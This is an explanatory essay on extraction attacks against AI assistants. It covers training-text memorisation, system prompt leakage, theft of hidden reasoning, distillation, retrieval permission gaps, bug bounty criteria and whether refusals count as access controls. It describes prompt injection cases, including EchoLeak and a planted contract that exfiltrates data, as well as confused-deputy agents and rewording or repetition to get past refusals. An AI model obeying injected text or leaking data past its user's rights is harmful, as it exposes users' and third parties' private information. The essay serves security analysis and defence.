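# Extraction attacks on AI systems: permitted information, access controls and the rules for testing

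## Extraction attacks and the information they seek

An extraction attack uses an AI system to recover information that the system's provider did not intend to give out. The system is usually a chatbot or assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The attacker may want a chapter of a novel from the training text, the instructions a company wrote for its chatbot, or a file that belongs to someone else.

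To the provider, most such attackers look like customers. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) takes as its standard case a legitimate user of a paid service who has no direct access to the training data and no knowledge of the algorithm. In many of the attacks it discusses, this user only sends queries and observes the answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this "query access" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), research on recovering training text also concentrates on query access.

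The same information can also leak without anyone querying the model, and security teams treat that as a different kind of fault. Microsoft's system for grading reports of flaws in its AI products has one category for information that an attacker infers by using the model itself, while a leak through, say, a badly configured storage account stays under the older categories. *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User* (2026), an entry in the OSV vulnerability database, describes a leak that didn't require querying the model. Open WebUI, a web interface for chatting with models, sent instructions that administrators had written for their models to any ordinary user who logged in. The fault was in ordinary web code, although the advisory cites a risk category for language models.

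### Six targets

Of the information that extraction attacks seek, memorised training text has been studied the longest. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and some passages end up encoded in them. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) distinguishes memorization, the encoding of a passage in the weights, from extraction, its reproduction in the output. The amount extracted varies greatly from case to case. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, by a measure that counts only long near-verbatim stretches. Most of their experiments on eleven books in copyright yielded 10% or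 less, and they decline to rank the models on these results. NIST reports that certain models also reveal personal details such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though the answers may attach an address to the wrong person.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator, the company offering the assistant, places before the user's conversation. It may set the tone, the subject and what the assistant should decline. Operators sometimes include other information too. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from the non-profit software security project OWASP, gives examples that include database credentials, transaction limits and descriptions of user roles. System prompts leak readily. NIST cites a study in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some pairings of model and dataset. NIST also observes that prompts can count as commercial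 secrets, while OWASP tells developers not to treat them as secrets. These positions are compatible because a prompt can be commercially valuable and still be poorly protected.

Hidden reasoning is a newer target. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, these steps can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the short chunks of text in which models read and write. The customer pays for these tokens, and they take up room in the model's working space, but OpenAI shows at most a summary of them. One reason to hide the full text is that a competitor could use it to train a smaller model to reason in the same way. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) traces this use through several years of research. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues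 (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from the systems of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found personal data and credentials in some of it.

Attackers target the model itself because it costs so much to make. Model extraction means using a model's answers to recover its weights or architecture, or to build a working copy. NIST cites a proof that exact recovery through queries is impossible, and a further result that making even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in general. Researchers have nonetheless recovered the previously unknown internal width of some commercial language models and, up to certain symmetries, one layer of their weights. Commercial imitators use a less demanding method called distillation, in which they train a second model on the first model's answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of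 more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract the full reasoning of Gemini, Google's model, apparently to reproduce that ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It adds that distillation does not typically endanger ordinary users, because the loss falls on the developer.

Documents that a model retrieves or reaches through a connected account never enter its weights. An assistant for business use normally relies on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents and gives the model relevant passages along with the question. The operator may intend the model to give only a general summary of a report or database, but a user can sometimes get the paragraphs or rows word for word, and NIST notes that asking for them may be enough. Connecting the model to email or other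 accounts gives it access to more information.

The last of the six targets is other users' inputs. Microsoft uses the term "input extraction" for an attack in which one user causes the model to reveal part of what another user submitted. Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, so one user's words can reach a later user only if the surrounding software passes them on, for instance through a shared memory or a mixed-up store of past conversations, or if the developer later trains on them.

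### One request from login to answer

Ana's employer buys accounts on a contract assistant, an online service shared by many corporate customers. Each customer has a tenant, a separate space for its own users and files. The operator runs the service on a model that another company developed and hosts. Ana asks the assistant how much notice she must give under her employment contract. A typical system handles her question in six steps.

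1. **Login.** The service establishes that the request comes from Ana's account, in her firm's tenant.
2. **Permission check.** Code looks up what that account may open. Her own contract is on the list; her colleagues' salary files are not, and neither is anything in another tenant.
3. **Retrieval.** A search runs over the documents that the account may open and copies the clause on notice periods into the request. The connected documents sit at this point of the path, as do any stored conversations of other users.
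4. **System prompt.** The software adds the operator's instructions in front of Ana's question and the retrieved clause. All three now form one text, the model's context.
5. **Model.** The model reads the context, writes its hidden reasoning and then drafts an answer. Its weights, with whatever training text they have memorised, do their work here and stay on the developer's servers.
6. **Output filter.** A separate program scans the draft for material the operator wants to hold back, such as long copied passages or the wording of the system prompt itself. If it finds none, Ana gets her answer.

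Some products check permissions during the search, some have no output filter, and an assistant that can act on its own may repeat retrieval and reasoning many times for a single question. The order of the steps still matters, because only the early ones use information about who Ana is and what she may see. The model then receives only text. NIST traces many weaknesses of these applications to that design, in which data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. If the search retrieves a colleague's salary file by mistake, the model may not mention it, or the filter may catch it, but no later step reliably checks whether Ana is entitled to read it. OWASP therefore says that privilege separation and authorization checks should happen outside the model, in deterministic code that can be audited.

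### Refusals, access controls and prompt injection

An access control is a check on who may reach which data or function, enforced by code outside the model. The permission check on Ana's request and the boundary between tenants are both access controls, and neither depends on how she phrases her question.

A refusal comes from the model itself, through its training or instructions in the system prompt, but it can read exactly like an access control. OWASP gives the example of a system prompt that tells the model to decline whenever a user requests information about another user. That instruction states a permission rule, but no code enforces it, and the result can change with the wording of the request. Refusals were uneven in the book experiments of Ahmed and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the opening of a book on a direct request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 declined,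 then complied with some of the many altered versions of the request that the researchers tried, and GPT-4.1 refused again after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. How much weight a refusal should carry is disputed. An output filter is harder to classify because it is code outside the model, like an access control, but generally checks what the answer contains rather than who asked.

Prompt injection is input written to make a model ignore its instructions. In direct injection the user writes this input, while in indirect injection a third party plants it in a document or web page that the model will later read, and the user is often the victim. If a supplier hid such text in a draft contract sent to Ana's firm, the assistant might pass private material to the supplier while Ana thought it was summarising the draft. NIST cites demonstrations of such attacks on assistants with access to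 email and users' uploaded files.

Injection and extraction overlap, but a plain question is often enough to extract information, and many injections have a different aim, such as producing a false summary. Injection changes what the model does with the material it can access, but it doesn't give Ana's account access to anything more. If the permission check has kept the salary file out of the context, no wording will produce it. The exception is an assistant that has wider rights than the person using it, for example one that searches the whole tenant under a single master account. Clever wording could then get Ana a file that her own account can't open, which is why OWASP advises operators to give each automated agent only the privileges its task requires.

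### Ana's six items and two questions

Answers from Ana's assistant might disclose any of six items or help someone reconstruct them.

| Item | Kind of target | Where it sits | What stands between Ana and it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public statute | Memorised training text, or a retrieved document | The weights or a document store | Usually nothing; at most a refusal to recite long texts |
| The operator's instructions | System prompt | The context, next to her question | A refusal, and perhaps an output filter |
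| Her own contract | Retrieved document | Her firm's tenant | A permission check that her account passes |
| A colleague's salary file | Connected document | Her firm's tenant | A permission check that her account should fail |
| Another customer's contract | Connected document, or another user's input | Another tenant | The boundary between tenants |
| The model's weights | The model itself | The developer's servers | No request returns the file; answers give only indirect evidence of it |

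Hidden reasoning has no row of its own because it can include information covered by several other rows, such as a line of the system prompt or a figure from a retrieved file.

For each item, there are two questions: whether Ana may have it, and whether she got past a control to obtain it. There are several tests for the first, and the ingenuity of her request does not change the answer. Security teams already grade leaks partly by what leaked. Microsoft, for example, rates the reconstruction of training records as "Important" when the data is confidential and "Low" when it is public. The second question is about how she obtained the item. Siva Kumar and colleagues rely on a similar distinction between tricking a system into a wrong response and circumventing a technological barrier.

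Whether a user is allowed to have information and whether she bypassed a control to get it are separate questions. If the assistant refuses to print Ana's own contract and she persuades it to, she gets information she is allowed to have and bypasses no control. If she borrows a manager's password to fetch the same contract, she is still allowed to read it, but she has bypassed a control. If the operator forgets the permission check and an innocent question returns a colleague's salary, Ana has information she is not allowed to have, but she has bypassed nothing. If she defeats the boundary between tenants and reads another customer's contract, she has bypassed a control and obtained information she is not allowed to have.

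The weights fit this scheme least well. Ana may use the model and read every answer it gives her. No single answer contains what the developer wants to protect. Somebody can begin to copy the model only by collecting a great many answers and training another model on them.

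## What counts as permitted information

Permitted information is whatever the account holder is entitled to have. In Ana's case, her employer decides this for its files, a legislature for its statutes, and the operator for its own instructions. What her assistant can output depends on its code, its training and, to some extent, chance, so whether it provides or refuses a piece of information doesn't change whether she is permitted to have it.

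Permission can rest on three grounds, one of which is the account's own rights. Ana's employer decides which files each employee may read, and the permission check enforces that decision. The check is usually good evidence of what the employer decided, but a bug in it doesn't entitle Ana to read more files.

Publication elsewhere is another ground. Anyone may read a public statute, whether on a government website or in text that a model memorised.

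The provider can also decide that an item it has never published is not secret, but only if it has the right to disclose that item. For example, an operator can waive secrecy for its own instructions, but not for a customer's letter in the same context.

None of these grounds requires the provider to supply the item through its assistant. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared successive versions of the instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Those for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, have a long new section against reproducing lyrics, poems or passages from books, even in part. Songs and poems first published before 1929 are exempt. The section appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison, a programmer who tracks these prompts, doubts that this is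 a coincidence. Users are allowed to read most of those lyrics elsewhere, so Claude's refusal to recite them is poor evidence that users are not allowed to have them.

### The argument that an odd route gives no new access

When a system refuses to give Ana her own contract but provides it after she rewords her request, many people's first thought is that nothing has leaked. Their reasoning has four premises.

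1. Whether Ana may have an item depends on the item, on her and on the three grounds. The wording of her request is not one of them.
2. At least one ground already covered this item before she made the request.
3. A person gains new access only by obtaining something she was not already entitled to have.
4. An extraction is a disclosure flaw only if it gives somebody new access.

The first three premises imply that Ana gained no new access, however contrived her request was. With the fourth, they imply that there is no disclosure flaw to fix.

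In the third premise, "access" means entitlement. Ana did gain something practical, since she now has the text in front of her and didn't before. Anyone who thinks ease of retrieval matters in itself will want to dispute the argument here, and two of the hard cases below depend on whether it does. The fourth premise covers only disclosure, so a borrowed password would still be a security problem, though of a different kind.

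The same rewording might also work on a file she may not see, but that would need separate evidence. Most real disputes are about the second premise, because someone has to show that a ground of permission covered the item.

### Google's criteria and Microsoft's bug bar

In October 2023 Google set out which reports about its AI products would qualify for its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Several of the rules depended on what the researcher obtained. Reconstructed training text qualified if it leaked "sensitive, non-public information" but not if it was "nonsensitive/public". Recovering a system prompt qualified only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Google also excluded harmful answers that were already available online.

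Google excluded other items on the same list for different reasons. It left out answers that appeared to contain copyrighted text because it had another channel for those complaints. It also left out jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its guardrails normally prevent. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google also found it hard to tell jailbreaks apart, so it was hard to know whom to pay for reporting one first, and it thought there might be infinitely many. These are reasons not to offer rewards for jailbreaks, but "out of scope" in a bounty should not be read as permission for users to have whatever a jailbreak produces.

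Google repeated the criteria in its later rules on product abuse, then announced a dedicated programme for AI flaws in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google staff who admitted that the earlier scope "wasn't always clear". SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the new programme covers attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval or exfiltrate a model's parameters. Google offers up to $15,000 for sensitive data taken from its main products. Prompt injection does not qualify in itself, but its consequences can. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster by Kotheimer and Di Bartolo for the DEF CON 34 security conference, includes data exfiltration caused by indirect injection. SecurityWeek mentions no rule on system prompts or public training text, so it is safer to treat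 the 2023 wording on both as out of date.

Microsoft no longer considers extraction of a system prompt a vulnerability, whether someone recovers the prompt by interacting with the service "or otherwise". *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which announced Microsoft's grading system in 2023, listed it as a vulnerability type, with a severity that depended on how confidential the prompt was. One column heading in the current version of the system still mentions system prompts, apparently a remnant of the old rule. For everything else that an attacker might infer from a model, the severity depends on the kind of attack and the classification of the data.

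| What the attacker obtains | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Unknown details of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A copy of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Sensitive properties of the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
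| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
| The service's system prompt | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability |

Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is, and it counts a finding only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident of the result. Its example of a reconstructed training record comes close to the third premise, because the attacker produces a copy "which would not have been possible without access to the model". A public record would normally fail that test. Microsoft still rates the reconstruction of a public record Low, although a strict reading of the argument would give it no rating. The argument therefore explains the direction of the grades better than their exact levels.

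The two companies' rules for system prompts also differ. Google's 2023 rules took the prompt's contents into account, while Microsoft's current rules exclude system prompts entirely. Microsoft would presumably still want to know about a database password inside a prompt, but would treat it as a leaked password.

### Developers that publish their system prompts

Some developers have removed much of the doubt about system prompts by publishing them. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, compared eight developers in November 2025. Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their chat products. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none for their frontier systems. The paper also quotes a measure in the EU's code of practice that requires signatories to include the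 system prompt in a Model Report, which is not the same as publishing it to users.

Anthropic still publishes some of its system prompts. Its *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for each current model, and that version is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and the published prompts do not cover the Claude API, which other companies use to build products on the model. Willison adds that the prompts for Claude Cowork and Claude Code are missing, as are instructions that the software adds for features such as memory. He learned about those instructions by questioning Fable 5.1. A model's description of its own context can be wrong, but Fable 5.1's description included rules for ending abusive conversations that its published prompt doesn't contain.

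xAI began publishing the prompts for its Grok assistant after two incidents in which, according to the Future of Life Institute, someone had changed them without authorization. In July 2025 Willison quoted a statement from xAI that it deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see them. He also noticed that a line which xAI blamed for antisemitic output was absent from the published history. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org*, an entry in a directory of open-source projects, still listed the collection about a year after its creation. That is thin evidence about how current the prompts are.

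Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major lab to publish its chat systems' prompts. This is hard to reconcile with xAI's collection of prompts, but it suggests that the other large developers had not started publishing theirs by April 2026.

For the same article, Willison asked Claude for the descriptions of its tools, which Anthropic leaves out of its published prompts, and Claude provided them. Claude's answer shows that users can get the descriptions, but only a decision by Anthropic would establish that they are allowed to. Anthropic may well not mind, given how much it publishes.

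### Hard cases

Details that are harmless separately can be dangerous when combined. A woman's employer, her gym and the hours of her evening class may each be public, but a stranger who saw them together on one page would know where to find her on Tuesday night. The second premise seems to hold for every detail, yet nobody published the profile. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* give a similar example from ordinary software. An app can legitimately let people import their contacts to see which friends use it, but without a limit on lookups, a spammer can use the same feature to build a large database of users.

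Anyone with a search engine and enough time could compile a profile that contains only published facts. But profiles from a model often contain guesses as well, and NIST found that models attach email addresses to the wrong people, so some of the "facts" may appear nowhere else. Microsoft has a separate entry for cases in which an attacker knows part of a training record and infers the rest, and it rates them Important for confidential data. Each published detail is permitted, but the profile as a whole needs its own justification. In the contacts example, the missing safeguard is a quota on lookups, which would leave single lookups available to everyone.

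When private data leaks into public training text, it is unclear whether publication makes it permitted information. Suppose thieves post a stolen hospital letter on a forum and a developer's crawler collects it. Google's 2023 wording doesn't settle whether the letter is permitted, because the letter is sensitive but no longer non-public, and the slash in "nonsensitive/public" could mean "and" or "or". Someone could argue that the letter is permitted because it is already online and the model adds nothing.

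The letter isn't permitted information, even though the thieves posted it on a forum. Publication should count as a ground only when somebody entitled to publish the item did so, and the thieves were not. The forum may also delete the letter while the weights keep it, in which case the model might be the only place where a stranger can still find it. If the forum post is still up, the extraction adds less harm, but the patient's claim to privacy is just as strong. The letter would also not be permitted under Microsoft's scheme if it keeps its "Confidential" label after the theft, but Microsoft's AI bug bar has no rule on whether it does.

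None of the three grounds gives a customer much claim to hidden reasoning, even though she paid for the tokens and they concern her question. Her account entitles her to the answer and at most a summary, the full text is not published anywhere, and the developer has decided to withhold it. Passages that the reasoning copies from her own contract remain permitted, because she was already entitled to them. Other passages may contain something more sensitive than the developer's private working, such as the credentials that Panfilov and colleagues came across.

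Microsoft's scheme has no entry for hidden reasoning. A single recovered passage about how to handle a question resembles a system prompt, whose disclosure Microsoft doesn't count as a vulnerability. Collecting a hundred thousand passages to train a competing model is more like model theft, which Microsoft can rate Critical. The two cases should be treated differently, even though the text is of the same kind.

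Harmful instructions that are already online satisfy the second premise, but the fourth is a problem. In 2023, Google accepted the argument's conclusion and excluded answers to harmful questions when the answers were available online. Microsoft has a similar rule for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a report is within scope if the output demonstrates information that is not readily available to the public. For its wider category of malicious uses, Microsoft considers whether the output significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources that harmful activity requires, and treats the scarcity of the information only as a supporting factor.

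The wider test seems better. A model that selects, corrects and adapts published material for a particular user provides labour as well as text, and the text's being public is little indication of the value of that labour. This doesn't refute the argument about access, but it gives the provider a reason to refuse that is unrelated to secrecy. The instructions for Fable 5.1 that Willison examined are consistent with both points. Under them, the model must decline to give specific dosing protocols for illegal drugs but may refer the user to three named harm-reduction websites. Microsoft likewise treats harmful output as a content issue, which is either in or out of scope and gets no severity rating.

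### Ana's six items, sorted

| Item | May Ana have it? | Reason | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public statute | Yes | Publication elsewhere | Nothing about her request |
| Her own contract | Yes | Her account's rights | A decision by her employer |
| The operator's instructions | Unsettled | The operator has neither published them nor waived secrecy | A decision by the operator |
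| A colleague's salary file | No | Her employer has not given her the right to read it | A new job in payroll |
| Another customer's contract | No | It belongs to another tenant | Publication or sharing by that customer |
| The model's weights | No | The developer keeps them to itself | An open release of the model |

Only the operator can decide whether Ana may read its instructions. If the assistant ran on Claude, the prompts that Anthropic publishes would not help her, because they are for Anthropic's own apps and the operator writes its own. Microsoft's view of system prompts applies only to reports about Microsoft's services, and it leaves open whether a prompt can be a trade secret, which is a legal question. If the instructions contain a password, Ana is not permitted to obtain it, even if the operator doesn't mind her reading the rest.

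Permission to read each of a model's answers doesn't include permission to build a working copy of the model from thousands of them. How seriously a provider treats such a copy depends on how it defines model theft. Microsoft's example of model theft is a functionally equivalent copy made from the model's answers alone, and it rates such theft Critical when the weights are confidential. Google's 2023 criteria would have put the same copy out of scope because the attacker had not extracted the exact architecture or weights.

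## Why a refusal differs from an access control

When Ana's AI assistant declines to open a colleague's salary file, a permission check may have blocked the request, or the model itself may have refused it. She can't tell which from one reply, but the difference shows when she tries again.

### What each mechanism depends on

An access control takes an account, an item and an action, such as reading or deleting, and returns yes or no. It does not use the text of Ana's request, so the answer changes only if somebody changes her rights or the code.

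A refusal depends on everything in the model's context, including the user's wording, the earlier conversation and any documents retrieved by search. Most services also choose each token partly at random, so even an identical request can get a different answer. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 99 times out of 100. If the attempts are independent, the probability that it complies at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for 100 attempts and 87% for 200. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than these figures. A provider can cut the attempts short by suspending suspicious accounts.

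Wording can also defeat ordinary code. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, someone types part of a database command into a box meant for a surname, and badly written software runs it. The standard fix is to send the command and the surname to the database separately, so that no surname can act as a command. Developers have no equally reliable fix for a language model, because its instructions and data arrive through the same channel. A developer can therefore fix a faulty permission check and confirm that the fix works, whereas training a model against one wording only makes similar wordings less likely to succeed.

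*OWASP's 2025 LLM risk update raises the bar on AI governance*, from the industry group NHIMG, offers a practical test of an access control, in which rephrased requests must not reach data outside the caller's scope. If one does, no effective control covers that route. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a strong refusal can also withstand a hundred rewordings. NHIMG therefore also tells organisations to verify that the system evaluates every request against the caller's identity and logs each use of a tool. Outside testers usually can't see whether it does either, so they should be careful about claiming to know what stopped them.

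### OWASP's advice on system prompts

OWASP's entry on system prompt leakage advises against putting permission rules in the system prompt, even though an operator can add one by typing a sentence. According to the entry, the real risk comes from putting a secret where the model can repeat it, or from leaving a permission decision to the model, rather than from the leak itself.

Secrets such as passwords don't belong in the system prompt. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker extracts a tool's credentials from the system prompt and uses them for other purposes. An attacker who extracted a database password could log in to the database directly, bypassing any restrictions in the assistant. The operator should keep the password in a separate program that queries the database for the model, so the model can request a record without the password entering its context.

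OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000, and warns that an attacker who learns the limit could exceed it. This would work only if the chatbot enforces the limit. If the payment system rejects larger transactions, the attacker has learned only a number that the bank probably publishes in its terms. The example is weak evidence that disclosure is dangerous, but it shows why the payment system should enforce the limit.

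In another scenario, a prompt prohibits running code. The attacker extracts the prompt, uses prompt injection to get around the prohibition, and runs code remotely. Reading the prohibition may have helped, but the attack was possible only because the application could run code and the only safeguard was an instruction in the prompt.

Hiding the prompt better wouldn't achieve much. OWASP expects attackers to work out many of the prompt's restrictions by using the application and watching its responses. It prefers guardrails outside the model, such as an independent program that inspects the output, to instructions in the prompt. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP advises the operator to split them among several agents with different privileges.

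These recommendations come from the 2025 edition of a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August. According to the security company Invicti, it renames the entry "Hidden Context Exposure" and extends it to any hidden operational context. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a summary by the security training company SecureFlag, includes retrieved policy text and descriptions of the tools the model can call in that context. An attacker who obtains only those descriptions has no password and has broken no rule, but knows which tools to target.

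SecureFlag rates the severity of a system prompt leak anywhere from informational to critical. A leak is informational if the prompt contains no secrets or security logic. It is critical if the prompt contains working credentials, or if the application relies on the prompt's secrecy for authorization and the leak gives an attacker a way into other systems. An operator that enforces all its permissions in code could publish its prompt and lose little except perhaps a commercial advantage.

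### Permission and bypass in one table

The two questions about Ana's six items, one about permission and one about bypassing a control, give four possible combinations.

| | No access control bypassed | Access control bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| The user may have the information | A model declines to recite a public statute, then recites it when the user rewords her request | A provider bans a user, who opens an account under another name and asks for the same statute |
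| The user may not have the information | A user asks about holiday dates, and the model adds a colleague's salary that no check had kept out of its context | A user takes over another customer's login session and reads that customer's contracts |

The ban took away the user's right to use the service, but she may still read the statute. The provider can close her new account, but it has no leak to investigate.

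The volunteered salary is the opposite case. The user did nothing to get it, yet her colleague has lost some privacy. The operator needs to find out how the file reached the context and who else received it. Training the model not to mention salaries would make the fault harder to notice, and the file would still reach the context.

A user who only rewords requests to a model, as with the statute, does not bypass an access control. That changes if the model or the software around it can act with someone else's access rights.

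### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own rights for someone else. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A company sold time on its computers, and customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. A customer ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place to save some output. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's rights instead, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

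As designed, the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the directory, which it could. The check did not take into account that the file name came from the customer. An AI assistant can fail in the same way when it has broad rights and acts on whatever text reaches it. OWASP has a separate list of risks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. The security company Aikido's guide to that list places confused deputies under "Identity and Privilege Abuse", along with agents that keep login keys in memory and agents that delegate work to other agents without limiting the rights they pass on.

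### An assistant that can read more than its user

Ana's firm keeps payroll files on a server that her account can't access. To make documents searchable, the assistant's software copies them, cuts them into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It stores these lists in an index. A search finds the passages closest in meaning to the question.

Copying a server's documents into a chatbot's search index doesn't automatically copy their permissions. *OWASP LLM top 10*, a guide from the cloud security company Wiz, warns that standard chatbot interfaces don't pass users' data permissions on to the index. If the search runs under a service account that can read everything, anyone who asks about pay may retrieve the payroll passages.

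Wiz recommends that operators label each document with the users or groups who may retrieve it and keep that label on every passage taken from it. The software should then remove any passages the user may not retrieve before it ranks the results. For Ana, this would remove the payroll passages, so the model would not receive them and would not need to refuse to reveal them.

Without the filter, Ana may get a salary file she isn't permitted to read. If she asked an innocent question, she bypassed nothing, since nothing on that route checked her rights. If she knew that the server denied her the file and deliberately had the assistant fetch it, she used the assistant's rights to get around the server's access control. It makes no difference whether the model refused at first. The server's rule and Ana's knowledge of it separate the two situations, though the operator has to make the same repair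 in both.

### An agent with no gate except the model

Suppose the assistant can also approve leave. Under its system prompt, only managers may approve leave, but the leave system accepts any approval the model sends. An employee claims to be a manager, and the model approves her leave.

The employee has not bypassed an access control, because the operator never built one, but she has still done something she wasn't permitted to do. The sentence in the prompt recorded her employer's decision about who may approve leave, and if the model had repeated that rule to her, she knew about it. A refusal can therefore be evidence about permission even though it is not a control. It is good evidence when it accurately states a rule made by someone with authority over the matter, but poor evidence when the model is just being cautious, for instance by refusing to print the employee's own contract.

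NHIMG observes that once a model can call tools or trigger actions, the risk moves from what it says to what it can do. NHIMG recommends that security teams govern the scope of those actions, the approval steps and the means of revoking access as they would for any privileged account. In this example, the leave system should check whether the requester is a manager, so that an employee could not get her leave approved by lying to the model.

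### Injected text in another person's session

In the EchoLeak attack, text injected by an attacker caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to leak secrets from its context through its displayed output. Wiz notes that the attack required no action from the user.

The attacker in such a case needs no account at the victim's firm. The victim's assistant already has access to her files, and its requests pass every permission check because she is entitled to see those files. The attacker only has to write instructions that the model follows. If the attack succeeds, he obtains information from behind a login that would have stopped him. The attack belongs in the same cell of the table as the stolen login session, although typing the same instructions into his own account would have got him none of the victim's files.

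Limiting the assistant to its user's rights stops Ana from reading salaries through the payroll search, but it is not enough against this attacker, who wants to use the victim's rights. Narrower rights can still reduce the loss. Aikido lists short-lived credentials, permissions limited to one task, a separate identity for each agent and an authorization check on every action. Operators can also require the user to approve anything the assistant sends outside the firm, though the user may approve a message without understanding it.

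It is unclear how common these attacks are. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), practitioners put injection first on OWASP's list for the third time running, although relatively few incidents have been recorded. The attacks may be rare, or victims may notice a data leak without discovering that injected text caused it.

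### How OpenAI and Google sort reports

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for abuse and safety risks that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. It has a separate Security Bug Bounty, and the teams can move reports between the two. Under Google's 2025 AI Vulnerability Reward Program, an issue is AI-related only if interaction with a generative AI system is an integral part of the flaw or abuse, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

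| What the tester reports | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns on particular harms | Out of scope; Google directs users to the feedback function in the product |
| Text that takes over another person's agent | Safety programme, if the attack works at least half the time | In scope if it leaks the victim's data or changes the victim's account |
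| Proprietary information | Safety programme, including information related to reasoning | Extraction of model parameters is in scope |
| Data or functions beyond the user's permissions | Security programme | Leaks of sensitive data and unauthorized use of server-side features are in scope |

Both companies exclude ordinary jailbreaks but accept attacks that turn an assistant against its user. TechRadar quotes Google's top reward category as attacks that modify a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". SecurityWeek reports that such an attack on a flagship product can earn $20,000, a third more than one that steals sensitive data.

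OpenAI gives examples of the jailbreaks it excludes, such as those that produce rude language or information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. It may make an exception for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw offers a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A missing permission check usually has a discrete fix, but a model's general tendency to comply with some kinds of request usually doesn't.

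Google's choice of reporting channel reflects a similar difference, because fixing a failed refusal is a job for the people who train the model. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that the feedback function in Google's products records the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "model-wide safety training".

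OpenAI treats proprietary information differently from other jailbreak results. Its safety programme accepts model outputs that return proprietary information related to reasoning, which Microsoft's severity ratings don't mention. The model only has to reveal something OpenAI meant to keep private, much as the model in the table revealed a colleague's salary, and the tester doesn't have to defeat an access control. The programme also covers ways of evading bans and suspensions, even if the banned user seeks only public information.

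The requirement that an injection work at least half the time reflects how variable model output is. A permission check, by contrast, would have a serious bug if it let strangers in on one attempt out of twenty. The threshold presumably helps reviewers reproduce reports, but it is a crude measure of danger. An attack that works on 10% of assistants would still succeed about 1,000 times if the attacker sent it to 10,000 of them.

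### The case for treating guardrails as controls

Guardrails are measures that restrict what a model does or outputs. They include refusals, as well as separate filters and classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers into allowed and forbidden kinds. There is a good argument for calling guardrails access controls. Every user of a model queries the same weights, and an operator can't limit one dangerous fact inside them to approved readers, so guardrails may be the only barrier between a user and that fact. The developer also put them there deliberately, and a user who meets a refusal generally knows it.

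Guardrails sometimes fail, but this alone doesn't distinguish a refusal from an access control. Repeated attempts raise the chance of guessing a password just as they raise the chance of getting past a refusal, and people still regard a password check as an access control.

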